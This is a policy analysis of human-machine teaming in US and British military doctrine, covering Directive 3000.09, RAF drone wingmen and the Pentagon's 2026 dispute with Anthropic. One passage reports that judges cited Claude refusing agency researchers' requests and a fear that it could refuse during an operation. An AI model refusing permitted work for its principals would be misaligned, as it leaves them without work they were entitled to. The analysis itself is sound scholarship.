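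This means software will take over much of the work in a headquarters before it replaces the infantry. Sparrow and Henschke started from nearly the same observation five years later and concluded that machines would end up commanding people. The ministry avoided that conclusion by holding that deciding how much risk to accept, and therefore how much to automate, "will remain a human responsibility" however well machines might do it.

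The ministry warned that this responsibility could become empty if software filters the information so that only one choice looks rational. The result would be "the illusion of a human made decision." An officer approving the top-ranked strike on a screen could be in that position, but the ministry gave no method for detecting it. Its doctrine center was still working on the subject in May 2024. Walker and Smeddle (2024) asked how human-machine teams make decisions in *Decision-making*, a background note for a longer paper on command.

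Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected the approach of "automate what you can, leave the humans to fill in the remainder," because the resulting systems would be cheap but fragile. Automation tends to reach its limits in a crisis, when someone who hasn't been paying attention must take over. The ministry quoted Major General Michael Vane's description of such duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In 2017, Robert Work described a person who watches until he sees a need to step in, which is close to the arrangement the ministry warned against.

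In British trials in 2016, operators could manage four or five systems at once, as long as none of them needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching four video feeds, but an operator flying a single drone through difficult terrain couldn't help ignoring the other systems. Paul Kaminski's four uncrewed wingmen are therefore probably close to the most one person can manage, and only while nothing goes wrong.

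Citing research from 2004, the ministry added that operators can control swarms of 80 or more aircraft if the swarm appears to them as a single object. But an operator who sees 80 aircraft as one object isn't checking what each of them is doing. If the aircraft carry weapons, the operator can approve an attack by the swarm without being able to judge the individual targets.

### What Britain calls autonomous

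The British paper says that the ministry does not operate, and does not plan to develop, lethal autonomous weapons. This policy is less strict than it looks next to American policy, because the two countries define the term differently. The American definition covers weapons that select their own targets, while the British one requires a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and be able to choose its own course of action.

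Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, meets the American definition because in automatic mode it finds and fires at incoming missiles without further orders. The ministry, however, called it "very highly automated" and did not count it as autonomous. A missile that followed a fixed list of ship types, like the one Work imagined, could also be autonomous under the American definition but only automated under the British one. Britain could thus make its promise without giving up weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

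The paper's annex is less rigid and describes autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on context. In *Shifting definitions?* (2018), the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed this as a sign of flexibility and thought pressure from campaigners and members of parliament had probably caused it. The ministry still opposed writing legal limits too early. It cited as a warning a Nevada law on driverless cars, which the state soon repealed. The law had defined autonomy so broadly that it restricted sales of cars with crash-avoidance systems. The ministry also suggested that highly automated weapons might one day comply with the laws of war better than people do, which would make it hard for a government to justify not using them.

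### Back to an offset

The British Army (2022) took up the phrase in its published approach to robotics, subtitled "Generating Human-Machine Teams." *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the Royal United Services Institute and an American group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, recommended that Britain and the United States pursue an offset strategy together. Like Work, it separated collaboration on mental tasks from teaming on physical ones.

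Their definition of teaming requires a feedback loop in which the person and the machine each change what the other does. A drone that classifies targets qualifies because its reports can change the operator's next decision. An artillery piece doesn't, because its operator can predict what it will do and it gives him no new information to respond to. By this standard, a guided missile that sends back no information after launch isn't part of a team, however sophisticated it is.

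Kaushal and colleagues also revived part of Work's argument about democracies. They expected Western armies to gain from trusting junior soldiers and from having less corruption and censorship than their rivals, even if both sides had the same technology. They were more cautious than Work about the technology and saw no lasting Western lead in AI. Their evidence came from three workshops in London and Washington, published research and consultations, so it shows what specialists expected but can't confirm the guide's claim that human-machine teams could outperform both people and machines.

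The guide gives two reasons why such teams might not last in their present form. Teams could serve as "stepping stones" toward greater autonomy, because soldiers would use them to develop and test the machines. And if a small group of operators controls a large force of machines, an enemy will try to kill the operators, perhaps at home. The guide compares this to Iraq's missile attack on an American barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991.

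### From Mosquito to StormFighter

Britain's first project to build a drone to accompany its planned new fighter lasted little more than a year. In early 2021 Spirit AeroSystems in Belfast received £30 million to build Mosquito, a demonstrator due to fly by the end of 2023. The RAF had dropped it by mid-2022. According to Airforce Technology's *Will Storm Fighter suffer the same fate as Mosquito?*, the head of the RAF said that it had learned a huge amount but now wanted systems it could use much sooner.

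The RAF got a much simpler aircraft, StormShroud, a small propeller drone that jams enemy radars to protect crewed fighters. The RAF ordered 24 and declared a minimum deployable capability on 1 April 2025, FlightGlobal reported. The RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight* gives the drone's cruising speed as 46 knots, or about 85 kilometers an hour. At that speed it needs about 70 minutes to cover 100 kilometers, while a jet at 900 kilometers an hour needs less than seven.

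StormShroud therefore can't fly beside a fighter, though it could leave an hour or more ahead of one. In practice, it is closer to a reusable jammer than to a wingman. The milestones the RAF lists for its first year include flying several of the drones together, but no flight with a fighter. Work on the drone's advanced autonomy has only begun.

Molinelli (2025), in *Expendable EW drones delivered to the Royal Air Force*, explained that the RAF sorts such drones into three tiers by how willing it is to lose them. Tier 1 aircraft such as StormShroud are expendable. Tier 2 aircraft cost more, but commanders can still accept losing some, while Tier 3 aircraft are closer in value to a crewed fighter and have to survive. Breaking Defense reported that Britain expects to have a range of these aircraft by 2030. The tiers are a sensible way to plan purchases, but they don't specify how decisions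 are divided between pilot and drone.

Britain returned to the idea of a jet-powered wingman on 16 July 2026, when a minister announced StormFighter with £300 million ($406 million) in funding and promised drones that would serve as both "guardian angel and attack dog" (Jennings, 2026, *RAF launches StormFighter CCA effort to become ‘Europe's first sixth-generation air force'*). The funding is about a sixth of what the US Air Force requested for its own collaborative aircraft in fiscal 2027 alone. At the time, the ministry had not yet issued formal requirements.

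A week later BAE Systems unveiled a candidate, Brontanax, about the size of a Hawk training jet. According to *Autonomous combat aircraft unveiled for Royal Air Force missions* (Taylor, 2026), a Typhoon pilot or a mission commander would control it from a distance. Flight trials are due to begin in the second half of 2027 (Shephard Media, *FIA 2026*, 2026). BAE expects the aircraft to enter service before the end of the decade, a tight schedule for a country whose earlier combat drones, including the stealthy Taranis, never reached service.

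The plan is also hard to reconcile with Work's request to avoid duplication. The Americans had already ordered aircraft for the same role, and Boeing's Ghost Bat was much further along in development. Britain's 2018 concept note does contain a fair argument for a national aircraft. It is very difficult to guarantee how software embedded in foreign equipment will behave, so the ministry wanted either a domestic industry or reliable ways to check what it bought. But if every ally follows that advice, NATO will have several kinds of wingman whose software is unfamiliar to pilots from other countries.

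The Royal Navy has also moved toward a mixed force. In mid-October 2026 it launched four single-use strike drones from the carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth, and BAE, whose subsidiary makes them, said all four reached their designated strike points. According to UA.News' *British Navy launches strike drones from aircraft carrier for first time* (2026), the navy wants drones to operate from its carriers alongside crewed F-35Bs.

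In November 2026 the head of the RAF, Sir Harv Smyth, wrote that uncrewed aircraft using AI would change military aviation as much as the move from propellers to jets had. Vesti.bg's *Следващият изтребител на Великобритания може да е последният пилотиран самолет на ВВС* (2026), a Bulgarian report on his article, says he expected Britain's last crewed fighter to be the one it is developing with Italy and Japan. UKNIP's *RAF Pilotless Fighter Jets Set for UK Flights in 2027* reports that the flights planned for 2027 involve prototypes, and that Smyth wanted people to remain responsible for operational decisions.

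Smyth argued that AI doesn't tire, black out in a hard turn or wear down mentally on a ten-hour mission. These are good reasons to take the pilot out of the cockpit, but they don't show that a pilot and a drone would fight better together than the drone would alone. The job he left to people was taking responsibility for the decision, which they can do from outside the cockpit.

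## Whether the doctrine limited autonomy

Sir Harv Smyth expects people to stay responsible for decisions after they have left the cockpit. Robert Work made a similar promise about lethal force whenever he explained the Third Offset. People have since understood that promise in three ways.

Robert Work presented the doctrine as a real limit on autonomy. In December 2016 he told a Brookings audience that Americans would put "many more strictures" on autonomous machines than their authoritarian rivals would. If he was right, there should be a Pentagon rule that requires a human partner, or at least a weapon that someone refused, delayed or redesigned because it lacked one.

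A more suspicious view is that talk of teams reassured people who worried about killer robots and left the Pentagon free to build what it liked. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, comes closest to this view, although it criticizes the Pentagon's written policy rather than the centaur idea. If this view is right, the rules would be flexible and no proposed weapon would have been refused.

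The remaining view is that human-machine teams were a temporary stage. They suited the machines of the mid-2010s, but better machines have since made the person unnecessary in some jobs. Tyler Cowen said this about chess, and Kaushal and colleagues thought human-machine teams might be "stepping stones" toward greater autonomy. If this view is right, the documents should show a firm early commitment to teams that weakened as the software improved.

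| View of the promise | Written rules | Weapons | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real limit | Require a human partner | Some refused or redesigned | Little, even as machines improve |
| Reassurance | Leave room for almost any weapon | None refused | The wording changes more than the rules |
| A stage | Require a partner, then stop | Teams first, then machines alone | Exceptions grow |

The views can overlap, since Work could have been sincere about the doctrine even if it had no effect. If the doctrine did limit autonomy, there could still be little evidence of it, because engineers don't propose weapons they expect their superiors to reject.

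### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The original version of the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09*, dates from 21 November 2012, two years before Chuck Hagel launched the Third Offset. Anything the directive prevented therefore can't be credited to Work's doctrine.

The directive's central sentence requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't fix a level, and judgment is a looser requirement than control, so a weapon that operates without human control after launch can comply. For example, a commander uses judgment when he studies an area, decides that only enemy ships are in it and launches a missile that will choose one of them.

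The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop," though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected both mistakes before the 2023 update. The Pentagon has made a stricter commitment on nuclear weapons. Its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use them, but the department made no such promise about conventional weapons.

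The directive requires a review by senior officials rather than a human partner for the weapon. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires their approval before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The undersecretary for research joins them for the first and the undersecretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, developers must show that the weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy using realistic countermeasures.

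*A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study (Deveraux, 2026), calls the policy "highly restrictive" about development. But the reviewers mainly ask whether the weapon is reliable, lawful and under its commanders' control, so a weapon can pass without a human partner, while a human-machine team could fail if it was poorly tested.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review under the 2023 version:

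- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, as long as they engage objects and not people
- similar supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use nonlethal means such as jamming against equipment

The directive does not cover cyber weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review required for every weapon.

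These exemptions resemble the areas where Work accepted delegation (missile defense, electronic warfare and cyber defense), and he was probably describing existing policy when he named them. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Under the 2012 text, a supervised automatic defense could skip the review only if it protected a base or vehicle with people in it. This exception grew as drones spread, which the stage view predicts, but it still requires a supervisor and excludes human targets.

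Work had a chance to make the centaur model policy when the Pentagon issued a version of the directive with minor changes on 8 May 2017, while he was still deputy secretary. The new version could have required a human partner for offensive weapons, as he had promised, but it didn't. The omission doesn't prove that Work was insincere, because the amendment seems to have been routine and rewriting a directive requires many offices to agree. It does mean that his rule about lethal force depended on his word alone, and he left office that summer.

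The 2023 version didn't add the rule either. In *NOTEWORTHY*, his annotated copy of the text, Scharre (2023) called it the first major update since 2012, but the Pentagon's announcement, reposted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023), said the core of the directive "remains unchanged." Experts told Breaking Defense that the update added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers through the review, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch complained that it "does nothing to curb the proliferation of autonomous weapons systems."

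No later revision seems to have replaced the 2023 version. In January 2026, Deveraux listed only the 2012, 2017 and 2023 versions. That July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still urging the Pentagon to update the definitions, arguing that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

### What Work would let a machine decide

Work's promise was stricter than the directive in one respect. At Brookings he said that a person would make every decision to use lethal force in an attack and that the machine would "simply execute" the order. He allowed delegation only where machine speed was critical. But later in the same talk he described the ranked list of ship types, which would let a machine choose the ship.

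Work also gave a reason for keeping people that could stop applying. When a reporter asked how the Pentagon could build decision aids without passing on a programmer's mistakes, he replied that the services would have to choose commanders who treated a machine's advice as options to consider and then relied on their own experience. If commanders were only going to do what the machine told them, he said, "then go automatic."

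By this standard, a commander justifies his role by sometimes overruling the machine and getting a better result. The standard is sensible, but it measures performance rather than morality. If commanders stop improving on the machine's advice, as correspondence chess players may have, Work's argument favors removing them. His promise then depends on the separate principle that only people should decide to kill, and he never said how much battlefield performance he would give up for that principle.

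After he left the Pentagon, Work described a smaller role for people. In a chapter on the history of the strategy, he expected new forms of "human-machine and machine-machine combat teaming." The 2015 speeches did not include machine-machine teams. In both versions, an early missile reports on the enemy's defenses so that later missiles can do better, but the steps in between differ.

| Step | December 2015 speech | Later chapter |
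|---|---|---|
| Observe | One missile climbs and watches the ships' defenses | Autonomous weapons gather information on enemy defenses |
| Propose | A learning machine suggests a response | Not mentioned |
| Decide | The mission commander adjusts the plan | Not mentioned |
| Carry out | A command changes the software in the next missiles | The later salvos change their own attack plans |

The chapter is a summary, so Work may have left the commander out to save space. He also kept people involved elsewhere, writing that the autonomous systems would be "human-supervised" and limited to narrow tasks, and that decision aids would offer courses of action for a commander to review. But supervising is a smaller job than the one the commander had in 2015, which was to decide.

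The vocabulary changed less than the role people were supposed to play, so someone who heard only the label could easily have missed the change. CNAS (2020) still expected "human-machine collaborative battle networks" to give American forces their advantage. In 2021, Axios quoted Work as saying that future battle networks would feature human-machine collaboration and operate at extreme speed.

### Where the money went

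In his December 2015 speech, Work told his audience not to expect $30 billion for the Third Offset in the 2017 budget. His own guess was $12 billion to $15 billion. The Pentagon later requested $18 billion over five years, including $3.6 billion in 2017. Work was probably referring to the five-year plan that accompanies each budget, in which case the request was 20 to 50 percent above his guess. If he meant a single year, it was less than a third of his guess.

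These figures are budget requests, and nobody seems to have published a total for what the Pentagon spent. The spending didn't commit the Pentagon to much. In December 2016 Work said the department had paid for many demonstrations, including some of new autonomous weapons and learning machines, but didn't have "the tails in our budget to sustain them." Ash Carter had wanted to let the next administration choose what to buy.

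Human-machine teaming received $3 billion of the $18 billion, an average of $600 million a year. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force alone requested about $2.5 billion for its drone wingmen. This large increase since Work's time counts against the idea that the Pentagon has moved past the teaming stage.

Spending on autonomy in general has grown faster. The Pentagon plans nearly $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group, about 22 times the wingman request. The comparison is rough because Congress had not approved the larger sum and much of it would buy drones that people fly or direct. Budgets also can't show how much a person decides, since a drone costs about the same whether or not someone approves each shot.

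### Looking for a weapon that somebody refused

A refusal to approve a weapon would be the best evidence that the doctrine limited autonomy, but the public record doesn't contain a clear case. Human Rights Watch pointed to a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. In January 2023 campaigners asked a Pentagon official whether any weapon had gone through the review since, and he said he couldn't comment on individual systems.

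Refusals may have happened in secret, but officials trying to persuade other governments that the United States was careful had good reason to mention one, even without naming the weapon.

The nearest public case is ATLAS, an Army system meant to let armored vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than by hand. In early 2019 the Army invited companies to help with it. After a press report described the vehicles as killing machines, the Army revised its notice to say that Directive 3000.09 applied and that policy hadn't changed, but it announced no change to the design. This fits the reassurance view fairly well, though the Army may have meant a human to fire the gun all along and worded the notice carelessly.

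A company can also avoid the senior review by designing the weapon so that an operator selects the target before launch and calling it semi-autonomous, even if no human makes decisions during the attack. The Pentagon put the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile in that category, although the missile has to find a moving ship by itself. The directive therefore probably influenced designs by encouraging developers to have a person choose the target before launch.

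The strongest evidence that the doctrine really limited autonomy is the Air Force's rule that only a human may order its drone wingmen to fire, which is stricter than the directive. An officer who learned about teaming from Work's speeches could well have written it. But the rule dates from years after the strategy ended, and pilots have their own reasons for wanting to control an armed drone that flies beside them. If the Air Force dropped the rule, a wingman that chose its own targets would still need the senior review, but not a human partner.

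### What Washington asked of other countries

In February 2023, three weeks after the United States updated the directive, the State Department presented an international version of the policy, a Political Declaration on the military use of AI, at a conference in The Hague. The declaration is a list of good practices with no legal force. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not.

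The first version included requests that governments use "appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing and using military AI and keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped both requests from the version it opened for endorsement that November, which instead called for military personnel to exercise "appropriate care." The later text probably attracted more governments, some of which may have objected to the nuclear passage, but it lacked the two sentences that most resembled Work's promise.

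The November version kept some practical advice that the centaur idea needs. Governments should train people to understand a system's limits so that they don't trust it too readily, and should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. An officer who follows this advice is more likely to catch a machine's mistakes, but neither measure requires him to be there when a weapon chooses its target.

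### Any lawful use

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy with different priorities. He wanted the department to adopt AI much faster, and judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than "imperfect alignment," meaning software that doesn't quite do what people intend. One of the strategy's projects would use AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts.

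The strategy did not replace Directive 3000.09 or set a new rule about human partners. The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so a supplier who agrees to any lawful use also agrees to those weapons.

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, would not agree. It was one of four American companies that signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress. The company said it had asked for two exceptions. It didn't want the Pentagon to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It said today's models were not "reliable enough" for such weapons, and it called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

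Anthropic objected to surveillance on principle but to autonomous weapons on technical grounds. Its limit on weapons would presumably lapse once models became reliable enough, just as the stage view treats the human partner as necessary only until machines are reliable enough.

The Pentagon demanded "unfettered access to Claude across all lawful purposes," according to CNBC. Its spokesman said in February that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement and objected only to a company setting the terms. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, described Anthropic's restrictions more broadly in November, saying in a CNBC interview reposted as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions go well beyond the two exceptions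 Anthropic described. The sides may have been talking about different drafts or documents.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Hegseth formally decided to do so on 3 March under two separate laws. CNBC reported that the military still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

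Anthropic sued over both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for "arrogance," according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's account, explains that the law doesn't require the supplier to have a bad motive. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms.

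The government's evidence was weaker than that suggests. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, that the government had urged the judges to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to accept it because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities." By then, the Pentagon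 had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems.

Neither court had to decide whether a weapon needs a human partner, so the rulings are weak evidence about the doctrine. But the negotiation is strong evidence that the doctrine set no binding limit. Anthropic's clause on weapons would have added no restriction if the Pentagon already had a rule against weapons without human involvement, yet the Pentagon gave up a supplier it was using in wartime rather than accept the company's terms.

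The Pentagon has a reasonable explanation for refusing the clause. A government can agree with a restriction and still not want a company to enforce it, because the company might interpret the words differently in the middle of a battle. But this doesn't explain why the department hasn't put the same limit in its own directive, where no company would have a say.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how little the existing policy adds to a contract. According to the text the company published at the end of February, the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive calls for judgment and a review, but not for control of each attack. The clause therefore has little effect on weapons that pass the review, unless another law or policy requires human control.

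### Moving the human to an earlier decision

Deveraux offers a different way to reconcile autonomous weapons with human responsibility. He argues that the terms "in," "on" and "out of the loop" focus too much on the last seconds of an attack. A person designs the weapon, gives it a mission and decides when and where to use it, so in his view a human is always in the loop. He quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who worked on AI ethics, as saying that the answer "depends upon where we draw the loop."

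He wants the Pentagon to define what appropriate human judgment means across the whole process, from planning to investigation. His framework has four parts:

- Certification: the military trains and certifies the people who plan for or use the weapons.
- Authority: a trained staff's normal planning of a lawful attack counts as the judgment needed to launch, and commanders don't keep the decision at an unnecessarily high level.
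- Restrictions: the services may limit target types and situations, but a checklist for each mission sets most of the limits.
- Accountability: commanders answer for the attacks they authorize, and the services investigate mistakes and share what they learn, as they do with aircraft accidents.

Deveraux's checklist would fill a gap in the directive, which concentrates on developing weapons and gives little guidance on using them. A commander who has permission to use an autonomous weapon currently learns little from the directive about how large an area the weapon may search or for how long. The checklist would make commanders consider those questions, and an investigation afterwards would test their answers.

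Deveraux's redefinition also makes Work's promise almost impossible to break. If a trained staff sends drones to search a valley for rocket launchers for six hours, and villagers drive similarly shaped trucks into it in the fifth hour, no person judges whether to attack those trucks. The human is out of the loop in the older language, but under Deveraux's definition the staff exercised its judgment when it sent the drones. If every weapon that a person launches has a human in the loop, the phrase can't distinguish a weapon that needs a person after launch from one that doesn't. The real limits are then the size of the area, the length of the search and the list of targets, and Deveraux leaves most of those limits to each mission.

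Deveraux goes furthest with missile defense, treating automatic protection against missiles as "human-machine teaming rather than employing autonomous weapons." Aegis in its automatic setting, which the directive counts as autonomous, would be relabeled as a team. He wrote as a researcher, not for the Pentagon, which has not adopted his framework. But the department would give up little by adopting it, since the framework would allow weapons that search for their own targets and still let officials say that humans are in control.

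### What Army writers now mean by a centaur

The word "centaur" was still in use at the Army War College in 2025, when two of its teachers, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox, proposed the "neocentaur" in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. The term describes human judgment paired with AI in the mental work of war, especially in headquarters. Barry and Wilcox preferred "hybrid" AI, which combines a generative model with software that follows explicit rules, because a planner who calculates how much fuel a brigade needs should get the same answer each time. They said the neocentaur model had been tested in classes and wargames, but they did not give separate scores for people, software and teams.

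Their main fear was "minotaur drift," in which a staff gradually gives a machine authority that its designers meant people to keep. An operations officer had told them that in a crisis it is often easier "to edit than create." Someone who edits a machine's plan may never think of the alternatives it left out. They cited a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 office workers, in which generative AI shifted people's effort from solving problems toward checking and assembling the machine's answers. The survey relied on workers' accounts of their own thinking and did not test soldiers, so it supports the worry but doesn't show how bad the drift would be in a headquarters.

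Barry and Wilcox would still allow some minotaurs below the strategic level, but only by a deliberate decision. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, they and Colonel Chase Metcalf described a "strategic centaur," a senior leader who uses AI to think faster without surrendering control. They tied the idea to the Third Offset and repeated Scharre's point about very fast chess. They expected armies in fast fighting to drift toward machines that pick the target and leave people few options, and wrote that this "may be appropriate" at the lower levels.

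The strategic centaur almost reverses what Work promised. He would let machines act alone in urgent defense but wanted a person to make each offensive decision to kill. The strategic centaur keeps people in charge of starting a war, setting its aims and ending it, but may leave the choice of targets to a machine. The paper has good grounds for expecting people to contribute more where there is time to think and no past case to copy. It also argues that Israel's use of Lavender made peace harder to reach, which suggests that choices about targets can't easily be separated from strategy.

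Teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles also remain in the Army's plans. On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, issued guidance that named six kinds of equipment to field faster by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. They were autonomous fires, combat vehicles, supply boats, breaching systems, reconnaissance and manned-unmanned teaming, in that order, though the order may not be meaningful. Teaming is now one of six items on the Army's list, whereas in 2015 Work called human-machine collaboration and combat teaming the big idea of the whole strategy.
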